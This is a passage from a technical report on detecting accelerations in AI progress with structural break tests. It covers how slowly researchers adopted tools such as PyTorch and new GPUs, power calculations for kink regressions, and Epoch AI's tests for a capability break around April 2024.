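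Other sources also show PyTorch taking the lead, but at different dates. *Lessons from Deep Learning applied to Scholarly Information Extraction* (2022) used software to extract such details from papers, and dates PyTorch's lead from 2018. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) examined code written by competitors on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions, and found that PyTorch overtook TensorFlow there only in late 2023. PyTorch therefore took the lead about five years later on Kaggle than in the papers.

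Researchers moved from TensorFlow to PyTorch quickly once the switch began. O'Connor (2021) reports in *PyTorch vs TensorFlow in 2023*, a guide on a company blog, that 55% of authors who used TensorFlow in 2018 moved to PyTorch in 2019, while 85% of PyTorch users stayed with it. Across eight publication venues, PyTorch's share of the papers that used either library rose from about 7% to almost 80%.

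O'Connor also gives figures from Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to their code. In the most recent quarter he covers, nearly 70% of 3,319 new code repositories used PyTorch and 4% used TensorFlow. PyTorch's share is lower than 80% partly because the total includes repositories that used neither library. According to Coursera, an online course provider, Meta closed the site in July 2025, so the series can no longer be extended.

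These figures have a serious weakness because a break test requires the adoption share among the researchers whose models make up the efficiency series. He's graph of conference shares leaves out papers with authors from Google or Facebook, but three of the five image classifiers that set records after AlexNet (GoogLeNet, MobileNet v1 and EfficientNet-b0) came from Google, where TensorFlow had what The Gradient calls a captive audience. PyTorch could have contributed to Google's two later records mainly through ideas its researchers picked up from PyTorch users elsewhere. OpenAI standardised on PyTorch only in 2020, three years after PyTorch's release.

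The shares also measure switching between libraries, not the move from hand-written code to a library. If most new PyTorch users came from TensorFlow, the effect on progress would come from PyTorch's advantage over TensorFlow, which is probably much smaller than its advantage over hand-written code.

### How quickly new GPUs reached notable models

Epoch AI counts the notable models (highly cited or state-of-the-art) trained on each type of chip. Delays in the table start at general availability, and the last two columns refer to the date by which half of a GPU's recorded models had appeared.

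| GPU | First notable model | Delay in years | Half of its notable models | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | June 2017 | 1.0 | March 2018 | 1.8 |
| V100 | January 2018 | 0.4 | January 2021 | 3.3 |
| A100 | April 2021 | 0.9 | March 2023 | 2.8 |
| H100 | November 2023 | 1.1 | October 2024 | 2.0 |

The H100's last delay is too short because the data end in August 2025, when researchers were still training models on that chip. The P100's figures are based on only five models.

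The halfway delay depends on both how soon researchers adopted a chip and how long they kept using it. The chip's share of each year's new models is more useful for a break test. By a rough count from the same data, the V100 was already used for 38% of the models with known hardware in 2018, its first full year, and its share peaked at about 46%. The A100 was used for none in 2020, about a quarter in 2021 and half in 2022. The H100 was used for 1 of 67 models in 2023 and 17 of 39 in 2024.

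No GPU in the table reached a share much above half, since Google trained many models on its own chips and older GPUs remained in use. Epoch AI estimates that for chips from the V100 onwards, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, where a frontier model is one among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Several generations are therefore in use at once, which spreads the effect of each one over time.

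Companies often don't disclose which chips they used. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* that Epoch AI's database gives the training hardware for only 38% of closed notable models. If the companies that got the first H100s were also the most secretive, the true lag was shorter than the table suggests.

### From experiment to publication

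Publication adds more delay. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement. Conference papers can take longer. NeurIPS usually collects papers in May and holds the conference in December, although many authors post a preprint in between.

Whether to add this delay depends on how the analyst measured adoption. The conference shares above already include it, because they are based on when papers appeared at conferences. If the efficiency series also uses publication dates, adding the delay would count it twice. Downloads, searches and chip sales record the start of use, so the delay should be added to a lag based on them.

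None of these measures includes the time needed to discover something with the tool. A researcher who switches to PyTorch in January may need a year of experiments to find a better architecture, and other groups need more time to build on it. The lag in an efficiency series is therefore probably longer than the measured adoption lag. The NanoGPT speedrun is probably an exception, because its contributors started using new PyTorch features quickly.

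### How a lag shrinks the estimated effect

Suppose that a tool raises the rate of progress by d doublings per year for those who use it. If a share F(t) of researchers use it at time t, and users and non-users contribute equally apart from the tool, the overall rate is

rate(t) = g + d × F(t)

where g is the old rate. With PyTorch's shares and an invented d of 0.75, the tool would have added about 0.28 doublings per year in 2018 and 0.51 in 2019. The series bends gradually over several years, with no corner at the release date.

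The efficiency gained by any date is d times the area under the adoption curve up to that date. Once everyone has adopted the tool, the series rises at the full new rate but stays below the path that immediate adoption would have produced. The gap is d times the average adoption lag. With d = 0.75 and an average lag of two years, the gap is 1.5 doublings.

To see what this does to a test, suppose that in the ten-point example, the tool comes out at year 4.5 but everyone starts using it at once at year 6.5. The analyst tests the release date and fits one line to years 0 to 4 and another to years 5 to 9. The first line is unaffected. The slope of the second line changes by the amount calculated here, leaving out noise:

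| Year | Distance from the middle year | Efficiency added by the tool | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.5d | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.5d | 1.5d |
| 9 | 2 | 2.5d | 5d |
| Sum | | | 6.5d |

The change in a fitted slope is the sum of the products divided by the sum of the squared distances. The squared distances sum to 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10, so the estimated slope change is 6.5d/10, or 65% of its true size. An acceleration of 0.75 doublings per year would be estimated at about 0.49. A kink regression, which forces the two lines to meet, also gives exactly 65%.

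The estimated effect shrinks quickly as the adoption delay grows. A one-year delay leaves 90% of the effect, and a three-year delay leaves 35%. A four-year delay leaves only 10%, because just the last data point then lies above the old trend.

The separate lines also show a drop that never happened. The second line can't fit both its early and late points, so it starts about 0.54 doublings below the first at year 4.5. An analyst might conclude that the tool initially set researchers back, perhaps while they were learning it, when it actually had no effect for two years.

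Gradual adoption has nearly the same effect as a sudden change with the same average lag. If use rises evenly from nobody at year 4.5 to everybody at year 8.5, the average lag is again two years and the estimate is 62% of d. If adoption follows a curve like PyTorch's, with shares of 7%, 38%, 67%, 75% and 80% in the five years after release, the estimate is 57% of d, partly because some researchers never switch. Only the 38% and 67% shares are direct conference counts.

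The formula treats all researchers alike, which is its weakest assumption. If the most productive groups adopt a tool first, its effect arrives sooner than F(t) implies. In a frontier series, a single group that adopts early and sets the next record can move the series. If leading groups are slow to switch because their large codebases use the old library, the effect arrives later.

### Ways to allow for the lag

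An analyst can allow for the lag in four ways. The table compares them with a test at the release date when adoption rises evenly over four years. The true d is 0.75 and the noise is 0.5 doublings per point. If adoption were immediate, a kink regression at the release date would estimate 0.75 on average, with a standard error of 0.22.

| Approach | Average estimate of d | Standard error | Main cost |
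|---|---|---|---|
| Kink at the release date | 0.46 | 0.22 | Underestimates the effect |
| Kink two years later, fixed in advance | 0.66 | 0.29 | Needs a good guess at the lag, and leaves three points after the date |
| Drop the first two years after release, separate lines | 0.64 | 0.39 | Discards a fifth of the data |
| Adoption curve in the regression | 0.75 | 0.33 | Needs accurate adoption data |
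| Search for the date | Depends on the date found | Varies | Needs a much larger effect to count as a break |

The simplest way to allow for slow adoption is to test a later date. Before seeing the efficiency data, the analyst might write down that PyTorch's effect should start in January 2019, because half of researchers had switched by about then. The test is valid only if the lag comes from adoption data or from experience with earlier tools. Trying several lags and reporting the best result is a date search, which requires the higher critical values.

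Dropping the phase-in years removes the need to describe how adoption progressed. The line before the release gives the old rate, and the line after the gap gives the new one. But short series have too few points for this. In this example, adoption takes four years, and dropping all of them would leave only year 9 for estimating the new rate. Dropping two years keeps years 7 and 8, when adoption is still incomplete, so the estimate remains too low. The standard error also rises to 0.39, the largest in the table.

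Putting adoption into the regression uses the most information. The right term depends on what the analyst is trying to explain. If the outcome is each year's gain in efficiency, the term is the adoption share F(t). If the outcome is efficiency itself, it is the running total of the share since release:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + d × (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_T)

Using the adoption share alone in an equation for efficiency would be a mistake, because the equation would then model a one-time gain that stops growing once adoption levels off.

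This method estimates d without bias if the adoption curve is correct. But if the researchers behind an efficiency series adopted the tool only half as much as the conference figures suggest, the estimate of d will be half its true value. The estimate would also include the effect of anything else that spread along a similar curve. And groups that were already progressing quickly might adopt new tools earlier, in which case adoption would follow progress instead of causing it.

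Searching for the break date requires no adoption data, but it raises the threshold for the F statistic in the ten-point example from 5.14 to almost 10. The search also fits a sharp change, so if adoption was gradual, the best-fitting date could fall anywhere in the phase-in. Confidence intervals for break dates are already wide when the change is sudden. The analyst then has to explain why a break in, say, 2019 should be attributed to a library from January 2017.

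If the adoption data come from the right population, the adoption curve is the best of these choices, and a later date fixed in advance is a reasonable substitute. Neither makes up for the lost information, and the remedies mostly correct the estimated size of the effect without making it much easier to detect. In the first four rows of the table, the average estimate is too small relative to its standard error to count as a break.

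### Several tools and one break

Even a perfectly dated break in 2017 would have too many possible causes. PyTorch came out in January, and TensorFlow 1.0, that library's first stable version, followed in February. Google researchers published the transformer in June. Nvidia's V100, its first chip with tensor cores (circuits specialised for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks), reached customers around September. Google's rival chip, the TPU v2, dates from the same year.

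In an annual series, all of these events fall on the same data point or between the same two, so a test for PyTorch and a test for the V100 use the same split and return the same F statistic. More precise efficiency estimates would not separate the events, because the equation contains a single date for all of them.

Monthly data would be of limited help because the tools also spread at the same time. In 2018, PyTorch accounted for 38% of the conference papers in He's counts, and the V100 accounted for 38% of the notable models with known hardware. Both shares rose in 2019. A regression on both adoption curves could not easily separate the two tools' effects, and it would also need a curve for the transformer, which spread through language research in the same years.

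Allowing for adoption lags adds possible causes for a break. If a tool can take from a few months to four years to show up in the data, a break in early 2019 could come from TensorFlow, PyTorch, the P100, the V100 or the transformer.

Choosing another year doesn't solve the problem. Residual networks, a major advance in image classification, appeared in December 2015, one month after TensorFlow. PyTorch 2.0 came out in March 2023, between the H100's arrival and the first notable model that Epoch AI records for it.

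### Tools with predecessors

A break test compares a period before the tool with a period after it, but researchers had similar tools before each of these releases. Theano could calculate derivatives automatically by 2010. Google's staff had used an internal system called DistBelief since about 2011, so for them TensorFlow replaced an existing tool. PyTorch took its name and much of its underlying code from Torch, which dates from 2002 and had many users at Facebook.

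PyTorch's best-known feature, eager mode, wasn't new either. In eager mode, the computer runs each operation as soon as it reaches that line of the program, which makes errors easier to find. Early versions of TensorFlow made the user define the whole calculation before running it. The Gradient credits Chainer, a Japanese library from 2015, with making eager mode popular, and TensorFlow made it the default in version 2.0. A TensorFlow user in late 2019 could therefore have had much of what PyTorch offered without being counted in PyTorch's adoption share.

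Some tools also stopped being separate. *Studying the Impact of TensorFlow and PyTorch Bindings on Machine Learning Software* (2024) notes that Caffe2, the successor to Caffe, merged into PyTorch in 2018, and that Keras became the main programming interface of TensorFlow 2. PyTorch and TensorFlow also pass most of their computation to kernels such as those in cuDNN. The Gradient suggests that this may be why TensorFlow never became substantially faster than PyTorch. An improvement to cuDNN would reach the users of both libraries at about the same time.

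Predecessors reduce the change that a test can find. If a share F₀ of researchers already had an equally good tool at the release date, the overall rate can rise by at most

d × (1 − F₀)

With d = 0.75 and F₀ = 0.4 (an invented figure), the acceleration is at most 0.45 doublings per year, even if every remaining researcher adopts the tool on the first day. A two-year delay would reduce the estimate to 65% of that, or about 0.29.

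## How large must an acceleration be to be detected?

The standard error of the slope change determines whether a test can detect a change as small as 0.29 doublings per year. An analyst can calculate this standard error before collecting any data.

### The standard error of a change in slope

We assume n evenly spaced points over T years, each with independent noise of standard deviation s. The break comes at a date known in advance, after a fraction q of the period, and the trend lines before and after it must meet there. Each point counts for one full interval, so ten annual points cover ten years.

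In any regression, the variance of a coefficient is s² divided by a sum of squares, which covers only the part of the coefficient's variable that the other terms in the equation cannot reproduce. For a single trend line, the variable is time and the only other term is a constant. The squared distances of the dates from their average add up to nT²/12, so the variance of a single slope is

12s² / (nT²)

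*Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998) uses the same relationship to calculate how long a monitoring station must run before it can detect a trend in ozone or ultraviolet radiation.

For a slope change, the variable is the kink term, which counts the years since the break. Replacing sums with integrals gives its variance in three steps:

1. The squared distances of the kink term from its own average add up to nT² × [(1 − q)³/3 − (1 − q)⁴/4].
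2. A straight line fitted to the kink term accounts for nT² × (1 − q)⁴(1 + 2q)²/12 of that total.
3. Subtracting the second amount from the first leaves nT² × q³(1 − q)³/3.

The variance of the estimated slope change is therefore

3s² / (nT²q³(1 − q)³)

With the break at the midpoint, the variance of the estimated change in slope is 192s²/(nT²). This is 16 times the variance of a single slope, so the standard error is four times as large. A straight line accounts for 80% of the variation in the kink term, and the change in slope can be estimated only from the shallow V that remains.

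Moving the break off-centre makes the estimate less precise. Compared with a break at the midpoint, the standard error is 1.3 times as large when the break comes 70% of the way through, twice as large at 80%, and 4.6 times as large at 90%.

### Applying it to the ten-point example

The formula gives a standard error of 0.219 doublings per year for the ten-point example. The exact sum over the ten separate points gives 0.224, so approximating the sum with integrals makes the standard error about 2% too low.

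As Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, point out, a test has 80% power when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. That figure assumes that the analyst knows the size of the noise. Here the analyst has to estimate it from ten points after fitting three coefficients, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.36 and the required effect to 3.27 standard errors. The minimum detectable acceleration is then

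3.27 × 0.224 = 0.73 doublings per year

The rate has to rise from 0.75 to 1.48 doublings per year, which is almost double. Smaller accelerations usually go undetected:

| True rate after the break | Multiple of the old rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.2 | 9% |
| 1.13 | 1.5 | 30% |
| 1.50 | 2.0 | 82% |
| 1.88 | 2.5 | 99% |

These conditions are nearly ideal because the break date is known and falls exactly in the middle of the sample, adoption is immediate, and the errors are independent. The next table shows the effect of relaxing them one at a time.

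| Test | Minimum detectable acceleration, in doublings per year | Multiple of the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kink at the midpoint | 0.73 | 2.0 |
| Separate lines, slope only | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| Chow test, slope and level together | 0.91 | 2.2 |
| Kink with three points after it | 0.96 | 2.3 |
| Search over five dates | At most 1.2 | At most 2.6 |
| Kink with two points after it | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Kink at release, adoption two years later | 1.5 | 3.0 |

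The figure for the date search is an upper limit, because the largest F over all dates is at least as large as the F at the true date.

In the last row, where adoption is late but sudden, a test at the release date recovers only 65% of the acceleration. That alone would raise the acceleration needed for detection from 2.0-fold to 2.5-fold. The misplaced kink also fits the data poorly, and the test counts the misfit as extra noise, which raises the requirement further, to about 3.0-fold.

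Testing at the correct date lowers the smallest detectable acceleration to 2.3-fold. The test still loses some sensitivity because only three data points follow the change, which choosing a different date can't fix. If adoption instead rises evenly over four years, the smallest acceleration that a test at the release date can detect is about 2.8-fold.

Correlated errors also increase the acceleration needed for detection, though it is hard to say by how much. Weatherhead and colleagues show that in a long series, a correlation of 0.5 between successive errors multiplies the standard error of a trend by 1.73. If the same factor applied to the ten-point example, the rate would have to rise 2.7-fold for the test to detect the change.

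That is probably too pessimistic for such a short series. The V gives opposite signs to the middle of the series and its ends, so a run of high estimates that lasts several years partly cancels out, and the standard error rises by only about 20%. An analyst who knew the correlation and simulated the critical value would need about a 2.2-fold rise. But ten points are too few to estimate the correlation, so 2.7-fold is a reasonable figure for a cautious analyst.

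### How many years would it take?

Solving the formula for time instead gives the length of series needed to detect a given acceleration with 80% power. The table keeps the old rate at 0.75 doublings per year and the noise at 0.5 doublings, with one data point per year.

| Multiple of the old rate | Years of data, break in the middle | Years after the break if the old trend and the noise are known exactly | Years of data if efficiency is a random walk |
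|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 10 | 3 | 17 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 4 | 58 |
| 1.2 | 27 | 7 | About 350 |

The third column is a lower limit that no real analyst could reach, because it assumes perfect knowledge of the past. Even with that knowledge, an analyst would need seven years of new data to detect a 1.2-fold acceleration.

The last column assumes that the 0.5 doublings are yearly shocks that permanently shift the series. Averaging then reduces the error much more slowly, and halving the acceleration makes the required series four times as long, compared with about 1.6 times for a straight trend. Real progress may be closer to this case. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes progress as long periods of small refinements separated by rare changes of architecture, and a straight line with independent noise fits that pattern poorly.

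With a straight trend, extending the series reduces the standard error more than adding points within the same period. Doubling the number of years, at one point per year, divides the standard error by 2.8, while doubling the number of points within the same years divides it by 1.4. Halving the noise divides it by two.

Monthly data over ten years would lower the minimum detectable acceleration to 1.24-fold if each monthly estimate were as noisy as an annual one and the errors were independent. But errors within a year are probably correlated, so the real gain would be smaller. If efficiency is a random walk, measuring it more often gives no extra information about its average rate of change.

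The number of years required is uncertain when the analyst has to estimate the correlation of the errors. In one ozone example from Weatherhead and colleagues, the estimate is about 14 years, with a 95% interval of 9 to 20 years when only two years of monthly data are available for estimating the correlation.

### Do published calculations agree?

Climate researchers have asked almost the same question about global warming. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) fitted two connected straight lines to annual temperatures from 1970 to 2023. The largest change in the fitted warming rate came after 2012, from 0.019 to 0.029 °C per year, an increase of 53%.

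If we ignore the slight correlation between years, the formula above gives a standard error of 0.0065 °C per year for their slope change, which matches the value they report. Their t-statistic was 1.53. The critical value would be 2.01 if the date of the change were known in advance, but it is 3.11 when the test accounts for searching for the date. To reach 3.11, the warming rate after 2012 would have to be 107% higher than before. With data up to 2040, an increase of about 40% would be enough.

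These percentages are thresholds for statistical significance, so a true increase of exactly 107% would be detected only about half the time. The same figures imply that detection with 80% power requires an increase of roughly 137%, to about 2.4 times the original rate. This is for a series of 54 annual points, 11 of them after the break.

Reducing noise can make an acceleration detectable without more years of data. Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says* describes a 2026 analysis by Foster and Rahmstorf that used the same statistical method but found an acceleration after first removing known natural variation from the temperatures. For ozone, *On detection of turnaround and recovery in trend for ozone* (2002) estimates that a plausible upward change in trend becomes detectable about seven to eight years after it begins.

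Health researchers usually calculate power by simulation. *Simulation-based power calculation for designing interrupted time series analyses of health policy interventions* (Zhang, Wagner and Ross-Degnan, 2011) found that power generally rises with series length and effect size, and tends to fall as the errors become more correlated. In its standard models, power was also lower when there were unequal numbers of points before and after the change. The variance formula implies the same pattern.

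*A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length Relationship* (Linden, 2025) allows a closer check of the formula. In its worked example, a clinic expects software that transcribes visits to change the weekly trend in billing by 0.20 units, with a correlation of 0.2 between successive errors. In Linden's simulations, detecting this change with 80% power takes 34 weeks of data. The formula, with the long-series correction for correlation, gives about 39 weeks if the noise is 1 unit, as in his main simulations.

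The formula agrees less well with Linden's simulations when the series is short and the errors are highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, a trend change of 0.15 is detectable in the simulations with 60 periods, close to the formula's 0.17. With 20 periods, the figures are 0.50 in the simulations and 0.87 from the formula. They differ partly because the long-series correction exaggerates the effect of correlation on so few points. Linden's method also tends to underestimate standard errors in short series, which increases both true and false positives.

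Linden considers his results for ten periods unreliable. Detection required effects up to four times as large as with 20 periods, and greater correlation often seemed to make a change easier to detect. He advises caution with any study of fewer than 20 periods, because a significant result might be a false positive.

Some rules of thumb are much less strict. Linden notes that a group within Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, accepts studies with as few as three data points before the change and three after it. Such a study would have 80% power at the noise level of the ten-point example only if the rate of progress rose 3.8-fold.

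However, *The performance of interrupted time series designs with a limited number of time points* concludes that many points are not always necessary. A few can be enough when the noise is small compared with the effect. If each estimate in the ten-point example were accurate to within about 0.1 doublings, those points would be enough to detect a 1.2-fold acceleration.

### The real efficiency series

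The calculation needs more assumptions for the real series. Unless otherwise stated, the table assumes a known break date, immediate adoption, independent errors and a straight trend on each side of the break. Each old rate is the average reported for that series.

| Series | Further assumptions | Multiple of the old rate needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, six records | Actual years, break at TensorFlow's release, scatter of 0.4 doublings | About 3 |
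| Hernandez and Brown, all 16 classifiers | Even spacing over eight years, break in the middle, scatter of 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 124 classifiers | Even spacing over 11 years, break in the middle, scatter of 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, about 180 language models | Even spacing over 12 years, break in the middle, scatter of 2.0 | 1.3 |
| NanoGPT speedrun, 77 records | Random walk, break in the middle of the 22 months | 1.9 |

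Fitting three coefficients to the six records from Hernandez and Brown leaves very little data for estimating the noise, so the slope change must be more than four standard errors from zero to be detected.

The figures for the two large datasets are too optimistic, though far better than the others. For the language models, the formula for a single slope implies a standard error of about 0.04 doublings per year. The 95% interval that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated for their average rate, 0.8 to 2.7 doublings per year, implies a standard error of about 0.47, more than ten times as large. Most of the uncertainty comes from separating the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs, and adding models with the same growth in compute does little to reduce it.

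The standard error of a slope change at the midpoint is four times that of a single slope. Based on the published interval, the standard error of the change would be about 1.9 doublings per year, so the rate would have to rise nearly fivefold for the change to be detected. The same calculation for Erdil and Besiroglu's classifiers gives a rise of about sevenfold.

These larger figures are overestimates, because a constant error in the compute adjustment cancels when compute grows steadily. The smallest detectable acceleration for the language models is therefore probably between 1.3-fold and fivefold. Narrowing that range would require simulating the whole estimation procedure, including the compute adjustment.

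Uneven release dates make an acceleration harder to detect. If the break were at the start of 2017 and only a tenth of the 180 language models came out before then, the optimistic figure for the smallest detectable acceleration would rise from 1.3-fold to about 1.45-fold.

The speedrun figure is calculated differently because each record builds on the previous one. The average record cuts training time by about 0.064 doublings. If records arrive at random and their sizes vary by about as much as their average, the measured rate in each half of the contest has a standard error of about 0.6 doublings per year. A few unusually large records or the early rush to apply published ideas would increase that error.

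For recent models, Ho, Denain and colleagues report that their capability scores can reveal rapid accelerations, although these scores measure capability, which depends on more than efficiency.

### What could a tool plausibly achieve?

Suppose that researchers spend 30% of their time writing code and that a new library halves it. Both figures are assumptions. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 70 + 15 = 85 days, so research speeds up by a factor of

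1 / 0.85 = 1.18

If algorithmic progress speeds up in proportion, the rate in the ten-point example rises from 0.75 to 0.88 doublings per year. A test would detect this increase of 0.13 about 8% of the time, barely above its false positive rate. Reaching 80% power would take 29 years of annual data.

Even a library that reduced coding time to zero would speed up research only 1.43-fold, because the other 70% of the work would take as long as before. The test would have about 24% power to detect a speedup of that size. To double the rate of progress, a tool would also have to shorten other work, make researchers' experiments more productive, or bring many more people into the field.

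The 1.18-fold effect is also below what the 180 language models could detect under the most favourable assumptions.

### Why a significant result would exaggerate the effect

When power is this low, a test can detect the tool's effect only if noise makes it look much larger than it is. In the ten-point example, significant estimates would average about 0.5 doublings per year in size, nearly four times the true increase of 0.13. An analyst would conclude that the library had sped up progress by about two thirds, when the true figure was 18%. About one significant result in twelve would wrongly suggest that the library had slowed progress.

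Gelman and Carlin call the average overstatement the exaggeration ratio. It is only 1.12 at 80% power but becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%. One of their examples is a study that reported a difference of 17 percentage points in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle. Because voters shift so little during election campaigns, Gelman and Carlin considered 2 points near the upper end of the plausible range. If the true difference was 2 points, the study's standard error of 8.1 points gave it 6% power, and a significant estimate would overstate the difference by a factor of 9.7 on average.

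The calculation depends on a realistic guess at the true effect, and that guess has to come from outside the data. If an analyst treats a significant estimate of 0.5 doublings per year as the true effect, the study appears to have about 50% power and the exaggeration looks modest. The coding-time calculation avoids this circularity because it does not use the efficiency series.

Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, quotes Gelman as saying that the method's value is fundamentally rhetorical, for designing studies and interpreting results, and that he would not use it in practice. Lakens contrasts this with the 2014 article, which recommended such calculations more forcefully. The disagreement is about how researchers should use the ratio, and the arithmetic behind it still holds.

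Even a positive result is weak evidence that the library helped. If a 1.18-fold speed-up and no effect are equally likely before the test, finding a break raises the probability of a speed-up to only about 62%, because a false positive is almost as likely as a true one. Finding no break lowers it only to 49%.

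## What have break tests on AI progress found?

Few researchers have tested an efficiency series for a break. Most published tests use capability scores instead, and those tests have found two accelerations, one among the leading models in 2024 and one at Anthropic since late 2025.

### Two efficiency series

An analyst can test for a change in the rate of progress by letting the equation have one rate before a certain date and another after it, then checking whether it predicts better than with a single rate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues looked for a change in their language-model data from 2012 to 2023 and found no evidence of a speed-up or a slowdown, but they called their check under-powered.

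How strongly the negative result counts against an acceleration depends on the smallest acceleration the check could detect, which is between 1.3-fold and fivefold. If it is 1.3-fold, the check would almost certainly have found a doubling of the rate. If it is fivefold, the check had only about an 11% chance of detecting a doubling, and the negative result should lower a reader's belief in one from 50% to 48%.

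The NanoGPT speedrun shows a clearer effect from a software tool. PyTorch's FlexAttention, which METR lists as record 12, gave a 30% speedup. That is 0.4 doublings if the 30% is the gain in speed, or 0.5 if it is the time saved, compared with about 0.064 for the average record. The jump is a single entry in the contest's log, so finding it doesn't require a break test. It is harder to tell whether the rate of progress also changed afterwards.

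A commenter on an online forum ran a Quandt-Andrews test on the speedrun and reported that the strongest break was at record 12, after which progress slowed. By the commenter's estimate, each doubling of the number of records cut training time by 43% before the break and by 31% after it.

This is weak evidence. The commenter posted a summary, written by Google's Gemini model, that gives no test statistic or critical value. The test also measures progress per record, which can slow down while progress per month stays the same if records come more often. The commenter notes that progress in calendar time was very uneven. METR's dates put the first 20 records in about eight months and the other 57 in about 14, so the pace rose from 2.5 to 4.1 records per month.

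The speedrun also resembles a random walk, so a standard slope test would probably find a false break. A better test would compare the logarithm of training time with calendar date, and take its critical value from simulated random walks.

### What a break in capability means

Capability scores depend on compute as well as algorithms. In the equation that Ho, Denain and colleagues use, growth in capability has two parts:

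growth in C = k × growth in log F + growth in b

Here k × growth in log F is the contribution of training compute, and growth in b is the contribution of better algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues find that the capability of record-setting models rises by 0.55 units per year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. In their main estimate, algorithms contribute about 0.30 units per year, which leaves 0.25 for compute.

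If capability starts to rise twice as fast while compute keeps growing at its old pace, the contribution of algorithms must nearly triple, from 0.30 to 0.85 units per year. But the capability scores would look the same if algorithms kept improving at their old pace and compute grew about three times as fast.

Many recent models use extra computing power to answer each question, which can raise their scores without any increase in training compute. The equation then counts the whole gain as better algorithms.

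### An alarm with many false positives

Ho, Denain and colleagues tested whether their method could detect a sudden acceleration. They simulated models whose capability rises linearly and then speeds up, along with benchmarks that get harder at a steady rate. They generated benchmark scores from this simulation, estimated each model's capability from the scores alone, and fitted two line segments to the record-setting models. The method searches for the break date and reports an acceleration if the later slope exceeds the earlier one by a set multiple.

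With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months. Noise affected detection time most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made little difference. The method detected a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one.

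The method is fast, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. This false positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period.

The rule for reporting an acceleration probably explains much of this. It compares the ratio of the slopes with a fixed threshold, without accounting for the uncertainty in that ratio. A few months after a supposed break, only a few models determine the later slope, so noise alone can easily double it. A significance test would require a much larger ratio at first and a smaller one as data accumulated.

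Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has just accelerated. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would raise that probability only to 23%. With a false positive rate of 5%, the probability would rise to 69%. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study. They call it fairly ad hoc and suggest that standard time-series methods might do better.

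On real data, the method places a break in April 2024 (a figure caption gives March). Capability rose by 0.352 units per year before the break and 0.689 after it, or 1.95 times as fast. This is just below the method's threshold of 2, so it does not count as a detected acceleration.

### The break in April 2024

Epoch AI ran a test closer to the standard ones on its Capabilities Index (ECI), a rescaled and regularly updated version of the same scores. Epoch took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It then fitted two lines that meet at a single bend, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend, a method known as a kink regression with a date search.

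The best-fitting date for the break was 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points per year before it and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85. The 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. This closely matches the result from Ho, Denain and colleagues, but the two are not independent, since they use the same method on overlapping data.

Epoch AI supports the break by comparing BIC, which is lower for the bent line (47.0) than for the straight one (50.4). The bent line also had the lower BIC in about 80% of 2,000 datasets resampled from the 17 points. Neither comparison controls the false positive rate. Even if the true rate were constant and the noise independent, the bent line would have the lower BIC in roughly one in seven series of this length.

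Epoch AI published the scores, so a proper date-search test is possible. Adding the bend reduces the residual sum of squares from 236.8 to 138.2, which gives an F-statistic of 10.0. If the noise is independent and normal with constant variance, the critical value for a search over these dates is about 9.3, so the test narrowly finds a break. Under the same assumptions, noise alone would produce an F-statistic this large about 4% of the time.

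The assumption of equal noise is clearly doubtful. Scores typically lie about 4.2 ECI points from the trend before September 2024 and 1.3 points afterwards. Four of the 17 records were set between December 2021 and March 2022, when the best score rose from 104.0 to 118.6. The first of these, DeepMind's Gopher, has an uncertainty range of 82 to 110. In the 23 months after March 2022, only GPT-4 set a record.

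Epoch AI reports that excluding models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions. This check helps address the noisiest scores, but it leaves GPT-4 as the only record-setting model before 2024, so the estimate of the earlier rate depends heavily on that one model. Epoch AI did not compare the bent line with a smooth curve, which would represent gradual acceleration with no particular break date.

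### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) makes that comparison. It fits eight curves to each measure, including a straight line, a line with one bend, an exponential curve and a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. Another option fits separate lines to reasoning models and to all other models. Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering.

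The analysts judged each curve by how well it predicted later data. They fitted it to the early part of a series, predicted the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. An overly flexible curve tends to predict poorly because it has fitted noise in the early data. The procedure does not have a fixed false positive rate, and Epoch AI describes its measure of uncertainty as approximate.

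More frequent releases can look like faster progress, so the analysts also tested a version of the data in which they drew a line between successive records and read off a value for each day. This gives a burst of releases no extra weight. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions of the data they tried.

Three of the four measures showed an acceleration:

| Measure | What it covers | Best description |
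|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks combined | Separate lines for reasoning models and others |
| METR's time horizon | Length of task that a model completes half the time, in human working time | Separate lines for reasoning models and others |
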